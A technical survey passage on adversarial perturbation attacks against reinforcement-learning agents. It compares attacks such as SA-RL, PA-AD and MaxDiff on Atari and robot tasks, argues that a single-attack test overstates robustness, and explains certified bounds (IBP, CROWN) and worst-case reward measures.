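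- If the actions are continuous, the target is a particular action, such as a set of forces on the joints. The actor minimises the distance ‖π(ŝ) − â‖.
- If the agent chooses at random from a list, the target is a direction in which to shift its probabilities. The actor shifts them as far in that direction as the budget allows.

SA-RL and PA-AD both read the full state, but PA-AD searches a much smaller space at each step. Against a DQN agent in an Atari game, its director picks one of at most 18 actions instead of choosing changes to 28,224 pixel values. If the agent chooses at random among 18 actions, the director sets 17 independent numbers, because the shifts in probability must add up to zero. For the Ant robot, the director chooses 8 joint forces instead of 111 changes to sensor readings.

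PA-AD also starts training as a stronger attack than SA-RL, because its actor always pushes the agent's choices as far as it can. Even with an untrained director, PA-AD works much like MaxDiff, while an untrained SA-RL attacker works much like random noise.

### What an "optimal formulation" guarantees

Sun and colleagues introduced a definition to separate attacks like SA-RL and PA-AD from one-step attacks. An attack has an optimal formulation if, for every task, agent and budget, each optimal solution of its objective is a strongest attacker:

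H_attack ⊆ H*

H_attack is the set of optimal solutions to the attack's objective. H* is the set of attackers within the budget that give the agent the lowest possible value in every state. By this definition, SA-RL has an optimal formulation, but MinBest, MinQ and MaxDiff do not. Sun and colleagues prove that PA-AD also has one for tasks with a finite number of states and actions.

If an agent always takes its top-rated action, the director can match the strongest attacker by naming, in each state, the action that attacker would force. If the attacker can force action a in some state, then at least one allowed observation makes the agent rate a above all other actions. When the director names a as the target, the actor looks for the allowed observation that gives a the largest lead, so it must also find one where a is ahead.

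Sun and colleagues show that, against an agent that chooses at random, the strongest attacker need only consider the furthest possible shift in the agent's probabilities in each direction. If the probabilities in one state move along a straight line while those in all other states stay the same, the agent's value only rises, only falls or stays constant. So if a partial shift hurts the agent, the full shift in that direction hurts it at least as much.

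One test used a task with two states, where the value of every allowed change to the policy could be plotted. PA-AD found the lowest value, but MinBest, MaxDiff and an attack that makes the worst action as likely as possible all missed it.

The theorem assumes that the actor solves its problem exactly. For a neural network, that means searching the whole ball of allowed observations, which is NP-hard in general. Sun and colleagues instead used one FGSM step against ordinary agents. For agents that choose their actions at random, they also replaced the requirement to follow the director's direction exactly with a weighted bonus for staying close to it. The weight made little difference. In Boxing, the agent's reward under attack stayed between 14 and 21 for weights from 0.2 to 5.

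A rough solution may be enough because ordinary agents are so easy to manipulate. Sun and colleagues picked random target actions for a DQN agent in Pong and ran 100 PGD steps with a budget of 0.005. The attack forced the target action every time, while an image classifier with a similar network chose the target label in only 15% of cases. They attribute the difference to training, since a classifier learns to rate the correct label far above the others, but DQN training doesn't encourage large gaps between the values of different actions.

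### An optimal objective is not an optimal attacker

Even when an attack's formulation is optimal, training may not find the best solution to the attacker's learning problem, and for large tasks deep reinforcement learning usually doesn't. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this for both SA-RL and PA-AD.

An attacker's training can fail even in a tiny task. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the agent observes only two numbers. The lowest possible reward is −200. With the same number of training steps, PA-AD lowered a DQN agent's reward to −199.45, while SA-RL lowered it only to −128. Both attacks have the same theoretical optimum, so the gap comes entirely from training. Sun and colleagues attribute it to MountainCar's sparse rewards, which give an attacker that learns from scratch little feedback.

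An attacker's training settings can matter as much as the choice of attack. Sun and colleagues trained attackers against a PPO agent on Walker2d, using 216 combinations of settings such as learning rates. The agent's reward without an attack was 4,472. Only one of the 216 SA-RL attackers lowered the reward to between 1,000 and 2,000. Most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, so a tester who trained a single SA-RL attacker would probably have concluded that the agent was robust. PA-AD was more reliable, but only about a fifth of its attackers lowered the reward below 2,000.

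Testers have to search for good attack settings again for each kind of agent. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that the settings that produce the strongest attackers against one kind of agent are often ineffective against another.

### Results on Atari agents

Sun and colleagues compared the attacks on agents without robust training. Their Atari agents used DQN or A2C, a close relative of A3C. The table shows average episode rewards over 1,000 episodes for five of the 13 combinations of game and agent.

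| Game and agent | ε | Clean | MinBest | MinQ | MaxDiff | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner, DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Boxing, DQN | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Freeway, DQN | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| Alien, DQN | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 938 | 869 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Seaquest, A2C | 0.005 | 1,752 | 356 | – | 46 | 1,752 | 4 |

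The RoadRunner budget is about an eighth of one grey level. With that budget, a tester could have reported anything from a nearly unharmed agent to a total failure, depending on the attack. The PA-AD result is unusual because it gives the agent's exact worst-case reward. It sets an upper bound of 0, and a RoadRunner score cannot fall below 0, so the worst-case reward must be 0.

The ranking of the one-step attacks by strength changes from game to game. MinQ was much stronger than MinBest in RoadRunner but had almost no effect in Boxing. MaxDiff was the weakest of the three in RoadRunner, Boxing and Freeway, yet it reduced the A2C agent's score in Seaquest almost to zero. No single one-step attack would have been a reliable test for all five agents.

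SA-RL did poorly even though its formulation is optimal. In RoadRunner, its result was close to the 44,725 that the agent earned under random noise. SA-RL had the same number of training steps as PA-AD and might have done better with more, but Sun and colleagues consider it impractical when observations are images.

PA-AD gave the lowest average reward in all 13 combinations, though not always by much. A DQN agent in Seaquest averaged 2,304 points under PA-AD and 2,337 under a version of MinBest with 10 gradient steps and momentum, which carries over part of each step's direction to the next. That difference is within the sampling error.

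### Results on robot agents

The robot tests used PPO agents and averaged results over 50 episodes. MinBest does not apply to continuous actions, and MinQ needs a Q-network, which these agents lack.

| Robot | ε | Clean | Random noise | MaxDiff | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
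| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

SA-RL is much more effective on these robot tasks than in Atari games because it has to choose at most 111 numbers per step. It even beat PA-AD on HalfCheetah, so no attack in the comparison is always the strongest. PA-AD's advantage was greatest on Ant, the robot with the most sensor readings.

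The Ant results also show how little a single attack can establish. Under MaxDiff, the agent keeps almost a third of its reward. Robust Sarsa reduces that to about 5%, and the two attacks with optimal formulations push the reward below zero. Unlike RoadRunner, Ant has no minimum score that would show the search is over, so a stronger attack might push the reward below −2,580.

The effort behind each column differs. The PA-AD results come from the strongest of 50 trained attackers, and the Robust Sarsa results from the best of 30 value functions. The SA-RL averages match those Zhang and colleagues published a year earlier, after training 100 to 200 attackers per agent. MaxDiff involves no training.

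In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks with the same budgets on their own PPO agents and found a different order. On Hopper, SA-RL lowered the reward to 79, Robust Sarsa to 756 and PA-AD only to 823. SA-RL also beat PA-AD on HalfCheetah, with −213 against −69, but PA-AD remained the strongest on Walker2d and Ant. MaxDiff and Robust Sarsa changed places on HalfCheetah, where the reward was 918 under MaxDiff and 1,049 under Robust Sarsa. The ranking of attacks thus depends on the task, the particular agent and how well each attacker's training happened to go.

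### Newer attacks

Attacks from 2025 and 2026 mostly try to make the search easier or extend it to new kinds of agents. *SEBA* (2025) presents a black-box attack on agents that control MuJoCo robots from images instead of sensor readings. PA-AD and SA-RL were both much weaker in this setting, although PA-AD had succeeded with Atari images. They also needed about 4 million environment steps to train an attacker, while SEBA needed 160,000 steps and a further 800,000 queries to the agent.

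*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises PA-AD for choosing each perturbation from the current state alone. Its own attack, AAT, links each perturbation to earlier ones and did more damage than the attacks it was compared with. But against an agent without memory, an optimal attacker needs only the current state. PA-AD's objective already has the worst case as its optimum, so if AAT beats PA-AD on such an agent, AAT's search must work better.

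Testers sometimes use an attack's name for a different method. *CIVA* (2026) introduces an attack on agents that learn a model of their environment from images, and lists PA-AD among its comparison attacks. The version of PA-AD it describes trains a network to output the perturbation directly, as SA-RL does, instead of using a director and an actor.

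## Why a test with one attack overstates robustness

An agent that keeps most of its reward under an attack may be robust, or the attack may have been poor. To see why a single test cannot separate the two explanations, it helps to split the agent's expected reward under an attack into two parts:

reward under attack = R_wc + gap, where gap ≥ 0

The gap cannot be negative, since R_wc is a minimum over all attackers within the budget. Its size depends on how well the attack searches, and it differs between agents because an attack that works well on one network may work poorly on another.

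Testing with one attack can rank agents incorrectly, because the gap between an agent's reward under the attack and its worst-case reward varies between agents. If the gap were the same for every agent, the scores would be too high but the ranking would be correct. Suppose agent A has a worst-case reward of 1,000 and agent B has 2,000. If the gap is 2,500 for A and 500 for B, A scores 3,500 under the attack and B scores 2,500, so the test wrongly ranks A above B.

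### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers ran into this problem first. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) helped make adaptive attacks the standard test. An adaptive attack is designed after a defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all new ones were by 2020.

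Better testing practice did not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defences from recent machine-learning conferences. The developers of almost all of them had already run adaptive attacks, but the new attacks still reduced the accuracy of every defence well below the published figure, in most cases to the level of an undefended classifier.

Tramèr and colleagues broke the 13 defences with well-known tools, and their attacks were usually simpler than the original ones. They link five of the cases to attacks that optimised a poor proxy for success, which could have failed even with a perfect search. Five cases called for a different search method or better settings. In three cases, the classifier's training had relied on an attack that was too weak. No single attack would have broken all 13 defences, and they conclude that testers cannot automate adaptive attacks.

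*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them with adaptive attacks. It identifies training on attacked images as one of the few defences that still hold up against such attacks.

### Robustly trained agents under different attacks

Sun and colleagues found similar weaknesses in reinforcement-learning agents. They tested three robustly trained agents on each of four robots, with the same budgets they had used for ordinary PPO agents. Their version of ATLA-PPO has a memory of earlier observations and also uses SA-PPO's training penalty. The table shows average rewards over 50 episodes.

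| Robot | Agent | Clean | Random noise | MaxDiff | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper | ATLA-PPO | 3,291 | 3,165 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA-PPO | 3,449 | 3,325 | 3,145 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2d | ATLA-PPO | 3,842 | 3,927 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
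| Walker2d | PA-ATLA-PPO | 4,178 | 4,129 | 4,024 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA-PPO | 6,157 | 6,164 | 5,790 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA-PPO | 6,289 | 6,215 | 5,961 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | ATLA-PPO | 5,359 | 5,366 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
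| Ant | PA-ATLA-PPO | 5,469 | 5,496 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

On Ant, SA-PPO loses no reward under MaxDiff, but it loses about a fifth of its clean reward under Robust Sarsa and about two fifths under SA-RL, and its reward falls below zero under PA-AD. A tester who ran only MaxDiff would therefore overstate the agent's worst-case reward by at least 5,958 points, which is more than its entire clean reward.

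MaxDiff and Robust Sarsa date from 2020, and SA-RL and PA-AD from 2021. In about a year, the lowest known reward for this agent fell from 3,412 to −1,296, although the agent had not changed.

SA-PPO's training helped somewhat, since an ordinary PPO agent on Ant did even worse under PA-AD, with a reward of −2,580. But the results under MaxDiff and Robust Sarsa did not indicate that the robustly trained agent could end up with a negative reward.

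Li and colleagues trained their own SA-PPO agent on Ant and tested it against PA-AD with the same budget as Sun and colleagues. Their agent earned a reward of 2,355, while the one Sun and colleagues tested earned −1,296. Li and colleagues may have trained a more robust agent or a weaker attacker. Their attacker for an ordinary PPO agent was strong, lowering its reward to −3,107, but that does not show that their attacker for SA-PPO was equally strong.

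### Attacks that aim at the wrong quantity

MaxDiff is a particularly poor test of SA-PPO, because SA-PPO's training penalises exactly the change that MaxDiff searches for. A good result under MaxDiff mainly confirms that training reduced that change. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO loses 8 points under MaxDiff but 1,120 under PA-AD.

One might reply that an agent whose actions barely change cannot lose much reward. Zhang and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2020, and Andam and colleagues have since corrected its constant and replaced the largest change over all states with an average:

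clean value − worst-case value ≤ 2 · R_max / (1 − γ)² · D

Both values are discounted rewards, and R_max is the largest size of any single reward. D, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the average change the strongest attacker makes to the agent's action probabilities. For an agent that always takes its top-rated action, D is the share of steps at which the attacker changes that action, with later steps counting for less.

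The guarantee is weak in practice. At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the constant is 20,000. Discounted reward ranges from −100 to 100, so the loss can never exceed 200, and the formula gives a lower limit than that only if D is below 1%. MaxDiff cannot prove that D is this small, because a gradient search may miss the largest change.

An attack that ignores reward can even help the agent. MaxDiff raises SA-PPO's reward on Ant by 370 points, about four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the critic attack raised the same agent's reward to 4,805 and random noise raised it to 4,986.

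The likely reason is that the agent's original behaviour was not the best possible, which is the explanation Oikarinen and colleagues gave for Atari games. An ordinary PPO agent earns 5,687 on the same robot, so SA-PPO had plenty of room to improve. The critic attack also raises SA-PPO's reward on Walker2d, from 4,487 to 4,875.

If an agent's reward under attack is higher than its clean reward, the attack is poor. The result doesn't show how the agent would cope with a good attack, and the clean reward is then a tighter upper bound on R_wc than the reward under attack.

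Robust Sarsa aims to lower reward, but it chooses each perturbation without planning for the ones that follow. How much this weakens the attack varies between agents. On Hopper, Robust Sarsa does almost as much damage to SA-PPO as SA-RL does, leaving a reward of 1,130 against 1,076. On Ant, the agent's reward is 901 points higher under Robust Sarsa than under SA-RL, and 4,708 points higher than under PA-AD. A tester who saw only the Hopper results might wrongly conclude that planning hardly matters.

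### Searches that fail

SA-RL and PA-AD target the worst-case reward and plan ahead, but their training can still fail to find the strongest attack. A tester can sometimes detect this failure without knowing the worst-case reward. If another attack within the same budget produces a clearly lower reward, the learned attacker is not the strongest.

This happened in the tests by Li and colleagues. On Hopper, their WocaR-RL agent kept 2,124 points under PA-AD but only 1,171 under Robust Sarsa, so PA-AD overstated its worst-case reward by at least 953 points. The failure also affected the ranking of the robustly trained agents:

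| Agent on Hopper | Reward under PA-AD | Lowest reward under six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 2,124 | 1,171 |
| RADIAL | 1,696 | 993 |
| SA-PPO | 1,286 | 1,286 |

SA-PPO ranks last under PA-AD alone but first when agents are ranked by their lowest reward across all six attacks. Its 115-point lead over WocaR-RL is small and may be due to chance, but the 838-point lead that WocaR-RL had under PA-AD has disappeared.

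Attacks often fail because their settings are poor, so Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier studies. Even a large search can work better for some agents than for others. To set the range of learning rates for their SA-RL attackers, Zhang and colleagues started from the learning rates of the attacker used in training for ATLA agents, and from the agent's own learning rates for the other agents. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but it doesn't ensure that the search was equally good for every agent.

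Misleading gradients can also make a network look robust when it isn't. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found this problem in seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference.

Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence called k-Winners-Take-All that deliberately makes gradients less useful to an attacker. In each layer, the network keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can alter which outputs are kept, so the network's predictions change abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. Harmful perturbations still exist, but gradient steps no longer lead to them. In such cases, an attack that tries many inputs and compares the results can work better.

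Gradient searches can also do worse than chance against agents. Sun and colleagues attacked a RADIAL-DQN agent in the Atari game RoadRunner with a budget of 3/255. All the gradient attacks took 30 steps per observation, so they used similar amounts of computation.

| Test | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No attack | 39,102 |
| MinQ | 39,866 |
| MinBest with momentum | 35,598 |
| Random noise | 23,766 |
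| MaxDiff | 18,994 |
| MinBest | 9,808 |
| PA-AD | 1,366 |

Here, random noise moves every pixel by the full budget in a random direction. It did more damage than MinQ or MinBest with momentum, even though both had access to the agent's network. The two versions of MinBest have the same objective, so the difference of almost 26,000 points between them must come from how they search for a perturbation. Momentum weakened MinBest in this test, but against a RADIAL-DQN agent in BankHeist, with the same budget, it strengthened the attack, lowering the reward from 801 to 460.

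Misleading gradients don't affect SA-RL because it never uses the agent's gradients. PA-AD does use them, so it could fail on a network that hides them, even if its director chooses well.

### Testing on the attack used in training

An agent that trains against an attack may learn to resist that attack in particular. Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020) raise this concern about earlier training methods in *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They propose training a second agent, without attacked observations, to copy a first one while making its preferred action stand out clearly from the others.

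Sun and colleagues trained an A2C agent to play BankHeist on observations perturbed by MaxDiff, then tested it with an attack budget of 1/255. The agent scored 743 without an attack and 752 under MaxDiff, so it seemed immune, but it scored 529 under PA-AD. This was still better than the 436 of an ordinary A2C agent, so the training had helped, but a test with MaxDiff alone would have greatly exaggerated the benefit.

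The same thing can happen with stronger attacks. ATLA-PPO trains against SA-RL attackers, while PA-ATLA-PPO trains against PA-AD attackers. On HalfCheetah, ATLA-PPO earns more reward than PA-ATLA-PPO under SA-RL (5,058 to 4,872) but less under PA-AD (2,576 to 3,840). The lead under SA-RL is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance, but on all four robots, each agent is ahead under the attack it trained on.

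When two attacks rank the same agents in opposite orders, at least one ranking must be wrong, because the agents' worst-case rewards have only one order. A tester can know this without knowing how the agents would perform under the strongest attack.

Testing an agent only with the attack it was trained against can overstate its robustness. On Hopper, PA-ATLA-PPO, which was trained against PA-AD, scores 2,521 points under that attack but only 1,529 under SA-RL. PA-AD was the strongest attack against the ordinary PPO agent there, so a tester might reasonably have chosen it as the only test. That test would have overstated PA-ATLA-PPO's worst-case reward by at least 992 points.

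Training on one attack can still protect an agent from others. Sun and colleagues repeated their comparison with at most half the training steps. PA-ATLA-PPO, which trains against the PA-AD attack, then beat ATLA-PPO on Walker2d and Ant even under SA-RL, the attack ATLA-PPO had trained on. Sun and colleagues attribute this to PA-AD's efficiency, since a stronger attacker early in training gives the agent more to learn from. But only testing with other attacks can show how far the protection extends.

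### When a weaker test might be enough

Testers might defend weak attacks as more realistic. Li and colleagues note that strong adversarial attacks are "relatively rare" in real deployments, and most sensor faults are not designed to make a robot fall. If the goal is to predict performance with a noisy sensor, the best test is to simulate that noise and report the average reward. SA-PPO's result of 4,986 on Ant under random noise is a fair estimate of that performance.

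MaxDiff and MinBest don't represent natural faults any better than PA-AD does, because no ordinary sensor calculates its errors from the gradients of the agent's network. These attacks also don't find the worst case. Random noise is an imperfect model of faults too, because a badly calibrated sensor can repeat the same error at every step.

An attack on an agent can be stronger than another that needs more access, so weaker tests are not justified simply because a real opponent may lack full access. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) raises the question of whether defences for image classifiers that fail against an attacker with full access might hold against one with less access. For agents, SA-RL does not need the agent's weights, yet it lowers SA-PPO's reward on Ant much further than MaxDiff, which does. Even Snooping, which computes its perturbations on an imitation of the agent, lowers the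 reward to 4,079, compared with 4,662 under MaxDiff.

SA-RL requires many practice episodes with the agent, as well as the true states and rewards. A tester who is confident that no opponent can obtain these can reasonably consider only attackers with less access. The worst-case reward over this smaller group may be higher, but any single attack from the group still gives only an upper bound on it, so a test with one attack can still overstate robustness.

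A researcher who only wants to know which of two agents is more robust may not need exact scores, and one attack is sometimes enough to rank them correctly. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO beats ordinary PPO by at least 1,788 points under each of MaxDiff, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD, so any one of these attacks would have led to the same conclusion.

The order is less stable when all the agents were trained for robustness. On Walker2d, SA-PPO comes first under random noise, ATLA-PPO under SA-RL and PA-ATLA-PPO under PA-AD. The size of a lead can also change with the attack. On HalfCheetah, ATLA-PPO is 2,166 points ahead of SA-PPO under MaxDiff but only 64 points ahead under PA-AD.

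To prove that agent A has a higher worst-case reward than agent B, a researcher must show that a certified lower bound on A's worst-case reward is higher than B's expected reward under some attack. Comparing the two agents' rewards under attack is not enough, however far apart they are, because each is only an upper bound on that agent's worst-case reward.

### What a single result can establish

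A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, even if the attack had a flawed objective, poor settings or no theory behind it. The tester only has to confirm that the perturbations stayed within the budget and that the reward was averaged over enough episodes. For SA-PPO on Ant under PA-AD, the average reward of −1,296 has a standard error of about 130, so the agent's expected reward under that attacker is almost certainly negative.

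A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, as two Atari agents tested by Sun and colleagues show. The MinQ attack did not lower the score of an SA-DQN agent in BankHeist with a budget of 1/255, or of a RADIAL-DQN agent in RoadRunner with a budget of 3/255. Judged by MinQ alone, both agents look completely robust at these budgets. But the PA-AD attack cut the RADIAL-DQN agent's score to 1,366, while the SA-DQN agent's score stayed at 1,237.

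For the SA-DQN agent, certified output bounds also give evidence that doesn't depend on any attack. They prove that, at more than 98% of steps in BankHeist, no perturbation within the budget can change the agent's action.

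## How greedy worst-case reward is computed

For an agent with few actions, such as the SA-DQN agent in BankHeist, certified output bounds give an interval for the value of each action. If the preferred action's interval lies entirely above all the others, no perturbation within the budget can change the agent's choice. Greedy worst-case reward (GWC) uses the same intervals to identify which actions the agent might choose under perturbation, so it can consider those actions instead of individual perturbations.

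An attack cannot give this kind of proof, however long it runs. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small image classifier that correctly classifies a handwritten 8. An attack with 200 gradient steps and ten random restarts failed to change the classification, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same size limit that caused the image to be classified as a 2.

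Exact bounds require a search of this kind, which is too slow for most agents. An exact solver called Reluplex can take several hours to analyse one input to a network with 300 units, according to *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018). Faster methods compute intervals that are wider than necessary but always contain the true output.

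### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest of the fast methods. It replaces each number in the network with an interval and passes the intervals forward one layer at a time.

A linear layer computes z = Wx + b, where W holds the weights and b the constants. IBP describes each input interval by its centre μ and its radius r, the distance from the centre to either end. The centres and radii after the layer are:

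μ′ = Wμ + b  and  r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is W with every minus sign removed, because a minus sign flips an interval without changing its width. A ReLU unit never lowers its output when its input rises, so IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval.

Suppose an agent observes two numbers, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and the budget is 0.1. Its network has two hidden units:

A = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

B = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.2)

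| Unit | Centre | Radius | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | [0.3, 0.9] | [0.3, 0.9] |
| B | 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −0.1 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | [−0.4, 0.2] | [0, 0.2] |

If the network values some action at A − B, IBP gives a lower bound of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and an upper bound of 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. Neither value is possible, because A and B reach their maximums of 0.9 and 0.2 at the same observation, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3. A therefore cannot be 0.3 when B is 0.2, and B cannot be 0 when A is 0.9. The true range of A − B is 0.3 to 0.8.

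IBP produces the wider interval because it treats A and B as if they could vary independently. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a reason why IBP's bounds are loose. IBP's advantage is speed, since it takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

### What tighter bounds gain and cost

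CROWN, the method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps track of how each unit depends on the original input. The difficult units are those like B, whose input can be either positive or negative. CROWN encloses the ReLU of such a unit between two straight lines. Over B's range, the upper line runs from 0 at the left end to 0.2 at the right end, which gives:

B ≤ (x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.6) / 3

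Subtracting this from A gives a lower bound on the action's value:

A − B ≥ (5x₁ − x₂ − 0.6) / 3

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.5, where it equals 0.3. This is the true minimum; IBP's lower bound was only 0.1. The upper bound stays at 0.9 because CROWN's lower line for B is 0.

In a deeper network, CROWN repeats this substitution layer by layer until only the input is left. It also needs an interval for every hidden unit before it can draw the lines. For a network with L layers of n units each, the whole computation takes roughly L × n times as long as running the network once.

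Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, timed IBP and CROWN on a small digit classifier. IBP took 0.006 seconds per image and CROWN took 0.25. At those speeds, bounds for a 1,000-step episode would take 6 seconds with IBP and about four minutes with CROWN. Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time, since CROWN needed more than 12 GB for a single colour image on a small four-layer convolutional network.

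A hybrid called CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden units and CROWN only for the final outputs. It took 0.011 seconds per image in the same test. Its running time depends on the number of outputs, so it suits Atari agents, which have few actions.

How much CROWN improves on IBP depends on how the network was trained. Lyu and colleagues found that in a normally trained network, more than 95% of the units could be either on or off within the budget, and CROWN's bounds were several orders of magnitude tighter than IBP's. In a network trained with IBP, most units were always off, so there was little room to tighten the bounds.

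CROWN can do worse than IBP on such networks. On a digit classifier trained with IBP, at a budget of 0.4, IBP failed to certify about 17% of the test images, while CROWN failed to certify more than 99%. Lyu and colleagues traced this to the way CROWN normally chooses its lower line, and proved that with a better choice, CROWN's bounds are never looser than IBP's.

A GWC score depends on the bounding method as well as the agent. Oikarinen and colleagues trained their RADIAL agents with IBP, which encourages tight IBP bounds. For an ordinary agent, the IBP intervals may be so wide that nearly every action seems possible.

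### The algorithm

To compute GWC, a tester plays an episode in which the algorithm, not the agent, makes the final choice of action:

1. In the true state s, compute the agent's clean value for each action. Also compute certified lower and upper bounds on each value over all observations in B_ε(s).
2. Find the highest of the lower bounds, and keep every action whose upper bound is at least that high.
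3. From the kept actions, choose the one with the lowest clean value. For an A3C agent, choose the one with the lowest clean probability.
4. Take that action in the environment and add the reward to the running total.
5. Repeat from the new state until the episode ends. The total is the GWC for that episode.

The kept actions form the possible-action set. If Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the lower and upper bounds for action i, the set is:

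Γ(s) = { i : Uᵢ ≥ max L }, where max L is the highest lower bound of any action

This set contains every action that an attacker could force. If a perturbation makes the agent choose action i, then i's value under that perturbation is at least as high as every other action's. Each action's value is at least its lower bound, so i's upper bound, Uᵢ, must be at least as high as the highest lower bound. The same holds with zero perturbation, so the set always contains the agent's normal choice.

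The following example shows one step for an agent with three actions:

| Action | Clean value | Certified bounds | Upper bound at least 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.0 | [1.5, 2.5] | Yes |
| Stay | 1.6 | [1.0, 2.1] | Yes |
| Right | 0.5 | [0.1, 1.4] | No |

Left has the highest lower bound, 1.5. Right would be the most harmful action, but its value can never exceed 1.4, so the agent will always prefer Left. Stay's value might reach 2.1 while Left's falls to 1.5, so the bounds do not rule out Stay. Of the two remaining actions, Stay has the lower clean value, so the algorithm takes Stay, whereas the undisturbed agent would choose Left.

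Slightly different bounds could change the outcome. If Right's upper bound were 1.5 instead of 1.4, the algorithm would take Right. If Left's lower bound were 1.8 and Stay's upper bound were 1.7, only Left would remain, and no attacker within the budget could change the agent's action at that step.

Forcing Stay may also be impossible, because its value of 2.1 and Left's value of 1.5 may need different perturbations. If every perturbation that raises Stay's value raises Left's by the same amount, Left's value is always 0.4 higher. A tester could detect this by bounding the difference between the two values. Gowal and colleagues do this for classifiers and get tighter results, but the GWC algorithm compares separate intervals.

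The algorithm ranks the kept actions by their clean values because the environment responds to the true state, not to what the agent sees. The clean value for Stay is the agent's estimate of the future reward if it stays. That estimate may be wrong, and it assumes that nobody disturbs the agent afterwards. For A3C the ranking is cruder, since a low probability shows only that the agent rarely chooses an action, not that the action does much harm.

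Many DQN agents compute each action's value as the sum of a value for the state and an "advantage" for the action. The state's value is the same for every action, so it cannot affect which one the agent prefers. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore compute bounds only on the advantages, because including the state's value would needlessly widen the bounds for every action.

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made earlier use of certified bounds on action values to protect an agent while it runs. Their agent sees an observation that may be wrong, considers every possible true state within the budget of that observation, and takes the action with the highest lower bound. With the intervals in the table, it would choose Left. A tester computing GWC knows the true state, so the bounds cover the false observations an attacker might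 show the agent.

### Linear cost without perturbations

Each step of the algorithm takes one run of the network for the clean values, about two more for the IBP bounds, a comparison of a few numbers and one step of the environment. This work doesn't depend on the number of earlier steps, so doubling an episode's length roughly doubles the computation. With IBP, a 1,000-step episode takes the equivalent of about 3,000 runs of the network.

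The bounds cover the whole ball of allowed observations at once, and the tester takes the chosen action directly, without constructing a perturbation that would make the agent choose it. Misleading gradients and badly tuned attackers therefore have no effect on GWC.

A low GWC score does not come with a working attack, so it may reflect a real weakness or only actions that no attacker could force. The score can also be too high, because the algorithm does not plan ahead.

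### Absolute worst-case reward

Oikarinen and colleagues define a second measure, absolute worst-case reward (AWC), which does plan ahead. It uses the same possible-action sets but tries every action in them:

1. Start with the initial state and a total reward of 0.
2. Compute the possible-action set for a state that is still waiting on the list.
3. Try each action in the set separately, and store each resulting state with its updated total.
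4. When a path reaches the end of the episode, compare its total with the lowest found so far.
5. Continue until no states remain. The lowest total is the AWC.

The tester needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, because several paths may branch off from it.

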